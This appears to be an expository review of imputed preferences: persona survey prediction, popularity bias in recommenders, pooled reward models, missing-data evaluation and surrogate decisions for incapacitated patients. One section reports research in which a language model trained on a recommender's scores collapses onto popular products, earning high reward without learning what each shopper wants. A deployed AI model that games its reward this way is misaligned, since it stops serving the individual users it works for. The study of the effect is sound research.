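In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's past answers predict their later ones. They chose 500 people from a panel of Dutch households for each of two tasks and gave language models only what those people had said before 2023. In one task, the models predicted answers to the panel's regular questions from 2023. The researchers counted only exact matches as correct.

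GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts about each person, and 53.1% with a written profile and the most relevant past answers. The best result from any model was 53.6%, by Gemini 3 Flash. So personal history raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about five percentage points.

The personas did best on questions that most people answer the same way, and for people whose patterns of answers were common. They did worst on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns. We would expect this if much of their accuracy came from predicting the usual answer, as it does for a program that always predicts yes. Their performance was fairly even across gender, age and type of household.

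The relevance of the history seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted a person's answers to a personality test nearly as well from the most relevant of that person's other answers as from all of them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments from a few of their other choices. It was right 53% of the time with five examples and 64% with ten, and adding more made little difference. In the main experiment it averaged 70.5%, about as accurate as surrogates.

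However, a language model may not make good use of relevant evidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's own decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and their predictions of that person's other decisions hardly improved. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time. Some of that accuracy must reflect views that many people share, but the comparison suggests that the 20 decisions contained information the language models failed to use.

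### From a group to one person

A system can be useful for surveys and still predict individuals' answers poorly. In Jia and colleagues' study, personal history improved GPT-5.4's predictions about the group much more than its predictions about each person. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.306, while exact matches rose by only five percentage points. A researcher might reasonably use such a system to try out a questionnaire and get a rough idea of how the public will answer.

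The group results have limits too. When Jia and colleagues sorted people into types by their answers and then sorted the personas the same way, the two sets of types had almost nothing in common. A company that used personas to divide its customers into types would probably get the types wrong. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer in their studies differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that we would expect about the same error from asking only ten people.

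A decision about one person should rest on how often that kind of prediction is right, rather than on overall accuracy, even if overall accuracy is high. A doctor who has a prediction that her patient would refuse treatment needs to know how often predictions of refusal are right. The program with personal information in our first example is 80% accurate. Its predictions of yes are right 70 times out of 80, or 88% of the time, but its predictions of no are right only half the time. The surrogates in Bryant and colleagues' study predicted that five patients would refuse the clot-dissolving drug, and were right about one. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a doctor who acted on those predictions would have withheld the drug from four patients who wanted it.

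## Do imputed preferences favour the majority?

If a program always predicts the most common answer, it is wrong only about people who would give a different one. Recommenders and reward models can do better because they use information about individuals. But they often have little information about a person, and their predictions for her then depend mostly on what other people like.

A system can reflect a majority's preference without exaggerating it. Suppose three-quarters of a site's members prefer one film and a quarter prefer another. If the site recommends each film to the people who prefer it, its recommendations are as varied as its members' tastes. If it recommends the first film to everybody, it amplifies the majority's taste, and a quarter of the members are recommended the film they like less.

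### Two tastes in one dimension

Suppose six people like films A and B, and two people like only film C. We write 1 for a film someone likes and 0 for a film she doesn't.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table has rank two. Its singular values measure how much each group's pattern contributes. The singular value of a block of ones is the square root of the number of ones, which gives √12, or 3.46, for the six people and √2, or 1.41, for the two. If developers allow only one dimension of taste, the closest possible table keeps the larger pattern and drops the smaller one. It reproduces the six people's tastes perfectly and predicts 0 for the other two on every film, including C. Only two of its 24 cells are wrong, but in the original table those were the only cells showing that the minority liked a film.

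A row of zeros gives the system no reason to recommend one film over another. If it then adds each film's average (0.75 for A and B, 0.25 for C), it will recommend A or B to two people who like neither.

The order of the steps matters, though. If the developers subtract the averages first and fit their one dimension to what is left, each of the six has the row (0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and each of the two has (−0.75, −0.75, 0.75), which is −3 times the first row. One dimension therefore describes both groups, and adding the averages back recovers every cell. So using averages need not harm a minority if the model has enough dimensions left to represent how the minority differs.

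A single dimension can't represent many differences in taste. If a ninth person joins and likes only a fourth film, D, the same procedure predicts 0.62 for C, 0.26 for D and 0.12 for A, so the site would recommend C to her. This happens because the dimension mainly separates people who like A and B from people who don't, and C is a more common choice than D among those who don't.

"Majority" here means the majority of the data, which may not be the majority of people. If the two people liked seven films each, their singular value would be √14, or about 3.74, and the one-dimensional table would keep their tastes and drop the tastes of the six people.

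*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) proves a more general version of the first result. It considers two groups who like entirely different items, and a system that drops every pattern whose singular value is below some threshold. If the threshold is above all of the minority's singular values and below all of the majority's, every majority user gets her favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item she doesn't like. The proof relies on ties instead of averages. The minority's predictions are all zero, so all the items tie for first place, and the system breaks ties in favour of popular items. A system that broke ties at random would recommend C to each of our two people a third of the time.

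Missing ratings can have the same effect. If the system has no ratings from minority users for items they like, the simplest table that fits the known ratings has zeros for all the minority's items. Two missing ratings can be enough in a table of a hundred cells. But as Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge, other tables may fit the ratings equally well, and a system might find one of those instead.

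### Popularity in real recommenders

Real people rarely divide into two groups with nothing in common. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in three kinds of recommender, each trained on three real datasets. They took each recommender's predicted scores for every user and item and extracted the strongest pattern, the one with the largest singular value. It closely matched the items' popularity, measured by how often people had interacted with each one. The cosine similarity between the two was consistently above 0.98, where 1 means that one list is a multiple of the other. In our example it is 0.97.

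This explains why the number of dimensions matters. When Lin and colleagues gave a matrix factorisation model fewer dimensions, the strongest pattern accounted for more of its predictions, and popular items took up more of its recommendations. The usual training method has a similar effect because the model learns the strongest pattern first. Many of the weaker patterns were still growing when training ended, so even a model with many dimensions may make little use of most of them.

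On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of users' interactions but 99.7% of the places in the model's recommendations. Some of this gap would exist even with perfect predictions. If someone chooses a popular item 86% of the time and nobody can tell when she will want something else, the site will be right most often if it recommends popular items every time. A recommender can therefore be accurate and still amplify the majority's taste.

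### Training a language model on imputed scores

The problem can get worse when developers use one model's predictions to train another. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this. The researchers first trained a small language model on Amazon shoppers' histories to name the next product each shopper would choose, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The language model proposed products for a shopper, and a separate recommender, which had learned from many shoppers' histories, scored each proposal for that shopper. These scores were imputed preferences, and they served as the reward, so training made high-scoring proposals more likely.

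The researchers tested the model on 15,750 shoppers for beauty products and 19,679 for sports products. They counted how many products it ranked first for at least one shopper. They also measured the hit rate, the share of shoppers whose actual next product was among the model's ten recommendations.

| Reward used in training | Beauty: different first choices | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different first choices | Sports: hit rate |
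|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Recommender's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, rescaled for each product | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training on the recommender's scores cut the number of different first choices by 36% for beauty products and 80% for sports products. The hit rate for beauty products barely changed, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the loss of variety. A second accuracy measure, which also depends on how high the right product appears in the list, fell slightly.

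The change affected some shoppers more than others. Li and colleagues looked separately at shoppers whose next product was of middling popularity, between the 20th and 80th percentiles. These shoppers made up 42% of the beauty group and 38% of the sports group. Their hit rate fell from 3.46% to 3.15% for beauty products and from 1.23% to 0.54% for sports products. The fall for beauty products is small, about 20 shoppers out of 6,586.

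The researchers also tried a version in which the language model identified each product by a single unique code instead of a series of codes describing it. The overall hit rate for sports products rose slightly, from 4.87% to 4.96%, because gains among shoppers with more common tastes outweighed losses among the others. For shoppers with middling tastes, the rate fell from 0.97% to 0.51%.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into the product's average score across a sample of 4,000 shopping histories and a personal part, which is the shopper's score minus that average. Suppose the recommender gives a shampoo 8 for Ann and 7 on average, and a soap 5 for Ann and 3 on average. The personal part is 1 for the shampoo and 2 for the soap. When the researchers trained the language model on the averages alone, it made only 32 different first choices for beauty products. When they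 trained it on the personal part alone, its choices were more varied than before training. The averages therefore contribute to the collapse, though the experiment does not measure how much.

The recommender's own scores varied between shoppers. When Li and colleagues had the same recommender rank all the products directly, it put 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products first across shoppers. Its information about individuals was also useful, since its hit rate for beauty products was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every shopper got the same list ordered by average score. Most of the variety disappeared when the language model learned from the scores, probably because proposing a product with a high average score earns a good reward for almost any shopper. The language model can therefore raise its reward without learning what each shopper wants.

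Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the number of different first choices hardly changed with random rewards. When the model was rewarded for naming the product the shopper chose next, the number rose to 1,659 for beauty products and fell only to 788 for sports products, and both hit rates improved. This comparison is not exact, because the researchers used a higher learning rate for that reward, but it suggests that a reward based on the shopper's own behaviour is less likely to cause the collapse. The collapse also occurred with three other recommenders as the source of scores, and with two larger language models on the beauty data.

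### One reward model for everyone

Reward models for chatbots usually have no part that varies by person, because developers pool everyone's comparisons. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B and the other 20% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.39 points, which accurately describes the group as a whole.

The amplification happens when developers train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it maximises this objective by giving A e^(1.39/β) times as often as B. When β is 1, that is four times as often, the same as the split among labellers. When β is 0.1, it is about a million times as often, so the 20% who prefer B will almost never see it.

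In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed early on how pooling preferences affects a minority. They proved that a single reward model must differ from a group's preferences by a minimum amount, which grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They then had GPT-4 play two groups of labellers with different preferences, trained a single reward model on the combined comparisons, and varied the sizes of the groups.

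| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When one group was twice the size of the other, the reward model was already worse than a coin toss for the smaller group. Overall accuracy would not necessarily reveal this. Weighting the last row by group size gives an overall accuracy of 68.9%, about the same as the 68.6% with equal groups.

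The researchers simulated these groups and chose how they differed, so the results show what can happen, not how often it does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that models systematically mispredict labellers in the minority even when they predict the majority well. According to those studies, disagreement between labellers often reflects real differences in preference, so developers who treat it as noise discard information.

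Gârbacea also describes pooled training as serving an average user who may not exist. This is a different problem from majority rule. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, a system that learns from choices between the two will favour short answers, and most people will be happy. A system that learns from average ratings might produce medium-length answers that neither group wants. Imputed preferences can fail a minority in either case, but the majority benefits only in the first.

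### Preferences that the options leave out

A minority can also lose out before anyone fits a model, if the people collecting preferences never offer what it wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and economic security or personal freedom. The study also collected 21 language models' answers to the same requests.

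People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' answers in English were almost all secular and favoured personal freedom. They matched only 41% of people's preferences. A typical set of four answers from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. If someone prefers traditional answers but has to choose among four secular ones, no method of imputation can recover that preference from her choice.

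Even in PRISM, a collection of conversations that researchers used to test personalised reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that the original answers were too similar for four standard training methods to learn these differences in values. They then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. This raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and all four methods learned the differences better.

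The models' answers failed to match most people's preferences, so it would be misleading to call this bias towards the majority. People lose out when their values differ from what language models produce by default, however many such people there are.

### Evidence that imputation is not always to blame

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that minorities were disadvantaged in data from people's own ratings. They drew groups of participants at random, let each group choose the language model it rated highest on average, and then measured how well that choice suited everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the whole American sample tended to be more satisfied than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

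This bias came from who got to choose and from imposing one model on everybody. Letting everyone choose would not have removed the second cause. When participants compared the most popular model with three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, so more than half preferred another model.

The average participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models. Kirk and colleagues also repeated their analysis with imputed values for the missing ratings, and they report no change in their conclusions. This may be evidence that imputation does not always erase minority tastes. However, PRISM was a favourable case because only about a third of the ratings were missing, and they were missing at random, since participants did not choose which models they saw.

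Leaving the gaps empty isn't neutral either. Suppose a film site has twelve members. Six prefer film A and six prefer film C, but four of those who prefer C never rate anything, so the site has six ratings for A and two for C. It can deal with the four silent members in several ways.

| Treatment of the four silent members | Total for A | Total for C | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 6 | 2 | 75% |
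| Count each as three-quarters for A | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Count each as preferring the more common choice | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Predict each one correctly from other information | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Ignoring the silent members already favours whoever answered most. Filling in the average preserves that advantage, and filling in the most likely answer increases it. Only good information about the silent members corrects it, and blank entries provide none. So anyone who objects to imputation on behalf of people who rarely answer has to show that the imputed answers are worse than no answers from them.

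### Remedies and their costs

Subtracting each product's average score from the reward takes little computation, because developers can calculate the averages once before training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this restored much of the lost variety and raised the hit rate for beauty products from 3.15% to 3.92% among shoppers with middling tastes. Dividing by how much each product's score varies between shoppers, as in the last row of the table, helped more.

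But subtracting the average also changes the goal. Ann's score was higher for the shampoo than for the soap, yet the soap ranks higher once we subtract the averages, because she likes it more than other people do. A site that subtracts averages recommends what is distinctive about a person's taste, which may not be what she likes best. The hit rate for beauty products fell from 8.43% to 8.13%. With the rescaled reward, the rate for shoppers whose next product was among the most popular fell from 15.6% to 14.2%.

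For sports products, by contrast, both corrections raised the overall hit rate. Subtracting only half of the average may be a reasonable compromise. When Li and colleagues did this for beauty products, the language model ranked 1,349 different products first, and its hit rate was 8.50%, almost the same as before the correction. They also caution that recommending a wider range of products does not by itself make a system fair to its users.

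Lin and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary recommenders by penalising the largest singular value during training. This raised a ranking score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.357 to 0.386 on MovieLens but lowered it slightly on a news dataset. Strengthening the penalty improved accuracy up to a point, then reduced it. Popularity is partly evidence of quality, so removing it completely loses information useful to everybody, including people with unusual tastes.

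Adding a second dimension would solve the problem completely in our first example. But Sharma and Karypis found that with real data, extra dimensions can make predictions worse where ratings are scarce, and the people who most need another dimension often have too little data to support it. Longer training also helps the model learn weaker patterns, but it takes more computation and can lead the model to fit noise.

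Chakraborty and colleagues sorted labellers into groups by their choices, fitted a reward model to each group, and trained the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off. In one test, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers better than the original model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards and 57.5% by the majority's. Training with a single reward model fitted to a ten-to-one mixture of majority and minority data gave 45% and 55%. The majority lost nothing in this test, but that will not always be true, because when groups want incompatible things from a single answer, optimising for the worst-off group gives a tiny group as much influence as a huge one.

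Gârbacea would go further and fit the system to each user, which avoids choosing between groups. But it is difficult to get enough data about each person. In the tests on PRISM described earlier, Meta Reward Modeling barely improved on a single shared model.

Users can also try to correct the system. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people would see.

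Suppose that in our first example the system drops any pattern with a singular value below 1.5, and three of the six people who like A and B also rate C at 0.9. The second singular value rises from 1.41 to 1.68, so the system keeps both patterns. The two people who like C now get it, and the three who helped them still get A or B. If all six rate C at 0.9, the plan fails because liking C now goes along with liking A and B. The second singular value falls to 1.17, so the system drops the second pattern and recommends C to all eight people.

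Fedorova and colleagues work out conditions under which such a campaign helps the minority and harms nobody, and they simulated one using data from Goodreads, a site for readers. Before the campaign, at least one of the recommender's two suggestions was right for 98.8% of test users, compared with 83% for guessing. But it often failed to suggest books by ten little-known authors, even to readers who had chosen them. One of these authors had 21 such readers in the test, and the recommender suggested his book to 10% of them. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of readers of popular books appeared to be interested in the ten authors. The recommender then suggested each author's book to at least 90% of the readers who wanted it, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

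Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers, and each author had only 10 to 26 test readers. The method also depends on people misreporting their own tastes. Advertisers and people running fake accounts can do the same, so a site that well-meaning readers can easily correct may also be easy to manipulate.

### When imputation amplifies the majority

Amplification is most likely when a system has too few dimensions for the tastes it has to describe, or too little data about people with unusual tastes. It is also likely when developers train a system to satisfy a group's modest preference every time. For example, a reward model may describe an 80–20 split correctly, but a language model trained on it may still give everyone the answer that the 80% prefer. These causes can also combine in the same system.

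Imputation may give the majority no advantage when the system has good information about individuals and uses it to give them different things. Li and colleagues' recommender did this when it ranked products directly, and the film site would do the same if it predicted its four silent members' preferences correctly. The method matters less than the data and what developers do with the predictions. PRISM's participants, for example, had rated about two-thirds of the models, and chance had determined which ratings were missing, whereas Netflix's customers had rated very few of the films and had chosen which ones to rate.

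## Can errors be found when nobody stated the preference?

Most tests of imputed preferences work like the Netflix contest, in which teams predicted ratings that the company had hidden, or held out. These tests are easy to run, but they check predictions only against ratings that people chose to give, while a recommender has to fill in the ratings that nobody gave.

### What held-out ratings miss

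Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, describe an extreme case in which people rate only things they would give five stars. A model trained on their ratings will predict five stars for everything. The ratings held back to test it will also all be five stars, so testing will show no errors. But if people would give one star to everything else, the model's predictions for the unrated items are as wrong as they could be.

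Held-out ratings also come mostly from people who rate a lot. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) describes data from Yahoo's internet radio service, where the most active of 15,400 listeners had rated about 65% of 1,000 songs and the least active had rated 1%. Hiding a tenth of all the ratings at random would hide about 65 of the most active listener's ratings and one of the least active listener's.

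Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, analysed 5,400 of these listeners, who in 2006 had also each rated ten songs that researchers picked for them at random. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the ones the listeners had rated in normal use. The survey setting doesn't seem to explain this, because the two ratings agreed well in the about 1,700 cases where a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and in normal use.

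The researchers estimated that if a listener would give a song five stars, there was a 22.5% chance that Yahoo already had the rating. For a one-star song, the chance was 1.4%. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But they reported rating songs they hated about as often as songs they liked, so the shortage of low ratings probably arose partly because the service used ratings to choose what to play, and listeners therefore seldom heard songs they would hate.

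A model that ignored these gaps mispredicted the ratings of random songs by 1.21 stars on average. The error fell to 0.71 when the researchers gave the same kind of model estimates of how likely each rating was to be observed, which they had calculated using random ratings from 400 other listeners. When the model had to learn these probabilities itself, it did much worse and tended to assign two stars to almost every missing rating.

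Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, showed that the ordinary test, which uses held-out ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate, can also select the wrong model. The model that ignored missing ratings did best on that test, but two models that accounted for them were clearly better at predicting ratings of randomly selected songs.

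Random songs are also an imperfect test, because listeners dislike most of them. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper that ranking random songs may mostly test whether a model can tell bad songs apart. Held-out ratings are the right test if a site only needs to predict how people will rate the films they are about to choose anyway.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked the ordinary held-out test against fuller data. For MovieLens, they used a dataset in which 51 members had said how interested they were in a large pool of suggested films. The researchers ranked 97 versions of common recommenders by how well each put very interesting films in its top ten, then ranked them again by held-out ratings. At best, the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared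 with 50% by chance. The recommender that did best on the fuller data came 40th in the held-out test that agreed most closely with that data.

The results were worse on *KuaiRec* (2022), a dataset that records how long 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos. Every version of the ordinary test that Parajuli and colleagues used agreed with the fuller data on fewer than half of the pairs, so a developer would have done better to reverse its ranking. They suggest, but did not test, that this may be partly because some of the recommenders treated viewing time as if it were a star rating.

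Another weakness of clicks as hidden answers is that a developer who tries to predict them is partly predicting the app's layout. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) studied six months of records from a news app. On days with recorded recommendations, only 11.3% of the articles people clicked were on their recommendation lists. Many clicks came through headlines, search and other parts of the app.

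### Weighting the answers that arrive

We can correct for missing answers if we know how likely we were to receive each one. Suppose a site predicts how 1,000 members would rate a horror film. Its predictions are more accurate for the 200 horror fans, who are also much more likely to rate the film.

| | Fans | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 800 |
| Average error, in stars | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of rating the film | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
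| Ratings the site receives | 100 | 40 |
| Weight of each rating | 2 | 20 |

The ordinary check averages the errors for the 140 members who rated the film:

(100 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.4) / 140 = 0.19

The true average for all 1,000 members is

(200 × 0.1 + 800 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.34

Inverse propensity weighting divides each observed error by its propensity, the chance that we would observe it. Each fan who rated the film then counts as two people, and each of the others counts as twenty:

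(100 × 2 × 0.1 + 40 × 20 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.34

The method recovers the true error if the 40 others who rated the film are typical of all 800. But each of them now stands for 20 people, so a few unusual members could change the result a lot.

The propensities also have to be right. If the site thought that one in ten of the others rated films like this, it would give each of them a weight of 10 and calculate an error of 0.18, which is no better than the ordinary check. The weights would add up to 600 when the site has 1,000 members, which would be a warning sign. Dividing by 600 instead of 1,000 gives 0.30, which is much closer to the true error. Researchers often use this version because it also tends to vary less from sample to sample.

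Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested weighting on a table of film ratings whose gaps they had filled in themselves, so they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the table, with high ratings more likely to appear, and compared two sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other did so to the same number of four-star films. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The ordinary unweighted check gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, whereas weighting gave the correct figures.

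Weighting can improve a model as well as test it. Schnabel and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model on the Yahoo listeners' ordinary ratings, with and without weights, and tested it on the random songs. The weights reduced the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. In a smaller dataset, 290 people rated coats they had looked at in an imitation online shop and 16 coats picked at random. There the error fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

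The main difficulty is finding the propensities. A company that decides at random what to show people can record the propensities, but when people choose for themselves, researchers have to estimate them. For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from 5% of the random ratings. For the coats, they used facts about the shoppers and the coats, which works only if nothing else affects both what people rate and how much they like it. In their simulations, using even poor estimates never made the check less accurate than using no weights. But in those simulations, the chance of seeing a rating depended only on its number of stars, as their method assumed. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking propensities in more complicated situations as an open problem.

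### When the chance of an answer is zero

Now suppose the site never shows the horror film to the 800 others, so none of them can rate it. The site then has no errors from them to weight, and no matter how it weights the fans' errors, it can only recover the fans' average error of 0.1.

A system could still predict the missing ratings with stronger assumptions. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works even for ratings nobody could have observed. Suppose Ann can never rate the horror film, but Ben gave it 2 stars and Cat gave it 4. All three have rated two other films. Ben gave them 5 and 1, Cat 3 and 5, and Ann 4 and 3, exactly halfway between Ben's and Cat's ratings. The method assumes that she would also be halfway between them on the horror film, and predicts 3.

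The prediction is right if the same mixture of Ben and Cat describes Ann's taste in this film too. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the shared dimensions of taste account for any link between what people would think of a film and whether they rate it, an assumption they call "fundamentally untestable". If Ann can't stand horror for a reason that affects none of her other ratings, the prediction will be wrong and nobody will find out.

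The same problem affects anyone who assumes that answers are missing at random. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) explains, for medical trials, that researchers cannot test that assumption with the data they have. They can report a tipping point, which is how different the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 200 of a site's 1,000 members vote on a new design and 140 of them (70%) want it. A majority of all members want it only if more than 360 of the 800 who didn't vote (45%) agree. The site's operators can't observe that percentage, but they can consider whether a gap of 25 points between voters and non-voters is believable.

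### Asking about the empty cells

A more direct check is to choose some imputed preferences at random and ask the people concerned. If 80 of 400 predictions are wrong, the error rate for the whole table is about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points, even if the table has billions of cells.

This estimate becomes less reliable as fewer people respond. Members of the film site that Chen and colleagues studied almost always ignored such questions, and those who answer may be unusually easy to predict. The Yahoo study used randomly chosen songs, but its 5,400 listeners were volunteers who had all rated at least ten of the songs before. It therefore can't show how well anyone could predict the tastes of people who never rate anything. A random sample also contains few people from small groups. Only about four of the 400 would come from a group that makes up 1% of members.

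A few real answers can correct a large number of predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their method for doing this *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To find out what share of people want something, we calculate

average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) for the people we asked

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a site's 10,000 members would want a new feature. The site asks 200 randomly chosen members whether they want it. The model had predicted that 72% of them would, but only 63% do, so its predictions are about 9 points too high. The corrected estimate for all members is 70 − 9 = 61%. If the model was wrong about 30 of the 200, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. It would be nearly 7 points using the 200 answers alone.

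The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but the people who answer must represent the people the site wants to know about. Poor predictions make the correction vary more and widen the margin of error. *PPI++* (2023) adds a way to give the predictions less weight when they do not help. If the site had counted its 10,000 predictions as real answers, it would have reported 70% with a margin of less than one point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the same mistake at the planning stage leads researchers to collect too few real answers.

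The correction applies only to the total. The site now has a good estimate of how many members want the feature, but the model is probably still wrong about 15% of them, and the site doesn't know which ones. The estimate may be good enough for deciding whether to build the feature, but it doesn't help the site decide whether to switch it on for a particular member.

### Finding the people a model gets wrong

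Reporting errors separately for different groups can reveal a problem that an average hides. In the horror example, the site could report an error of 0.1 for fans and 0.4 for the others without estimating any propensities. Sharma and Karypis found larger errors where ratings were scarce, so they designed models that use fewer dimensions of taste, or different weights, in those cases. At best, these models reduced the error by 53% for films with few ratings, but only by 8% for people with few ratings.

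Developers have to decide which groups to check, and they may not think of the one that matters. They also need some answers from each group. If the only people who hate horror and rate the film are the few who unexpectedly enjoyed it, the error measured for that group will be misleading too.

A system can also withhold uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues show how to calculate a range for a single missing rating as well as a best guess. A site might fill in the rating if the range is 3.3 to 3.7 stars and leave it blank if the range is 1.5 to 5. This would prevent errors that come from having too little data, but not those that come from a false assumption. The range depends on the same assumptions as the prediction, so Ann's range could be narrow even if her predicted rating is wrong.

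Abstaining can also reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes or short histories, because the system will most often leave gaps for them and the site may ignore those gaps.

The person an inference is about can find errors that nobody else could. Monteiro and colleagues showed people what a language model could infer from their ChatGPT histories, using a tool that linked each inference to the messages behind it. Some participants wanted to correct or remove inferences they considered wrong or misleading. A random check would be unlikely to find one person's error, but she might recognise it on sight. Seeing the messages would also help her tell whether the system had misread a joke or treated a question she asked for a friend as her own.

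However, a developer can't estimate the error rate from such corrections. People correct only the errors they notice and care about, so the corrections aren't a random sample of the errors. A site that receives ten corrections a month may have ten errors or ten million. Few people would read through thousands of inferences about themselves, so a site could ask them to review a short random selection, along with any inference it is about to act on. Even then, someone who has no firm view may accept whatever the system suggests.

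### The patient who can never confirm it

None of these ways of asking works for a patient like S, who is in a persistent vegetative state. The chance of getting her answer is zero. Earp and colleagues explain why a prediction about such a patient is so hard to validate:

- There may be no record of what she wanted or how she thought about the question.
- She can't answer now, although any attitudes she can still express may be clues.
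- If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't say afterwards whether they were right.
- If she recovers, her answer then may differ from the one she would have given before. The illness or its treatment may have changed her so deeply that some philosophers would question whether she is the same person.

The last difficulty is that treatment can change what a patient wants, so her gratitude after recovery doesn't show that doctors predicted her earlier preference correctly. This is easy to overlook because gratitude seems like the best possible confirmation.

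Earp and colleagues argue that this difficulty comes from incapacity itself, so it affects a husband's guess as much as an algorithm's. They therefore propose describing hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves, recording what treatment they would want, and checking whether relatives or the algorithm match those answers more often.

This comparison can show which method is better without showing how often either is right about unconscious patients. Applying the result to S assumes, perhaps wrongly, that relatives and predictors lose about the same amount of accuracy when the illnesses are real rather than imaginary. A predictor trained on survey answers is tested on the same kind of answer. S's husband may be bad at guessing how she would fill in a questionnaire but remember how she behaved when she was seriously ill. The predictor's lead could then be smaller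 at the bedside than in the test, or disappear.

Doctors can find some of a predictor's errors without an answer from the patient. Earp and colleagues accept their critics' point that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change a language model's output. If a doctor prompts a predictor politely and it forecasts that S would refuse feeding, then prompts it bluntly and it forecasts that S would accept, at least one forecast is wrong. Passing this test doesn't show that a predictor is accurate, because its forecasts could be consistent and all wrong.

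### Errors that no answer would reveal

So far we have assumed that each person has a definite preference, whether or not anyone can find out what it is. The evidence on constructed preferences suggests that some people don't have one until somebody asks.

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would want a certain treatment. Seventy have a settled view, and the other 30 are equally likely to say yes or no on any given day. A predictor gets 63 of the 70 right and matches about 15 of the other 30 by luck. The predictor makes about 22 errors, but only 7 are mistakes about what somebody wants. If the researchers asked everyone again a month later, those 7 would contradict the predictor again, while about half of the other 15 would agree with it.

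Better data could correct the predictions for the 7 but not for the 30, because any definite prediction about the 30's answers will be wrong half the time. The mistake is to attribute a definite preference to them at all. The predictor makes the same mistake about the 15 people whose answers it happened to match, but a test that asks each person once counts those predictions as successes.

The remedies also differ. Asking more people will reveal the errors if their views are settled. Otherwise, researchers need to repeat or reword the questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. They could then have the predictor give each of the 30 people a 50% chance of saying yes, which would be accurate.

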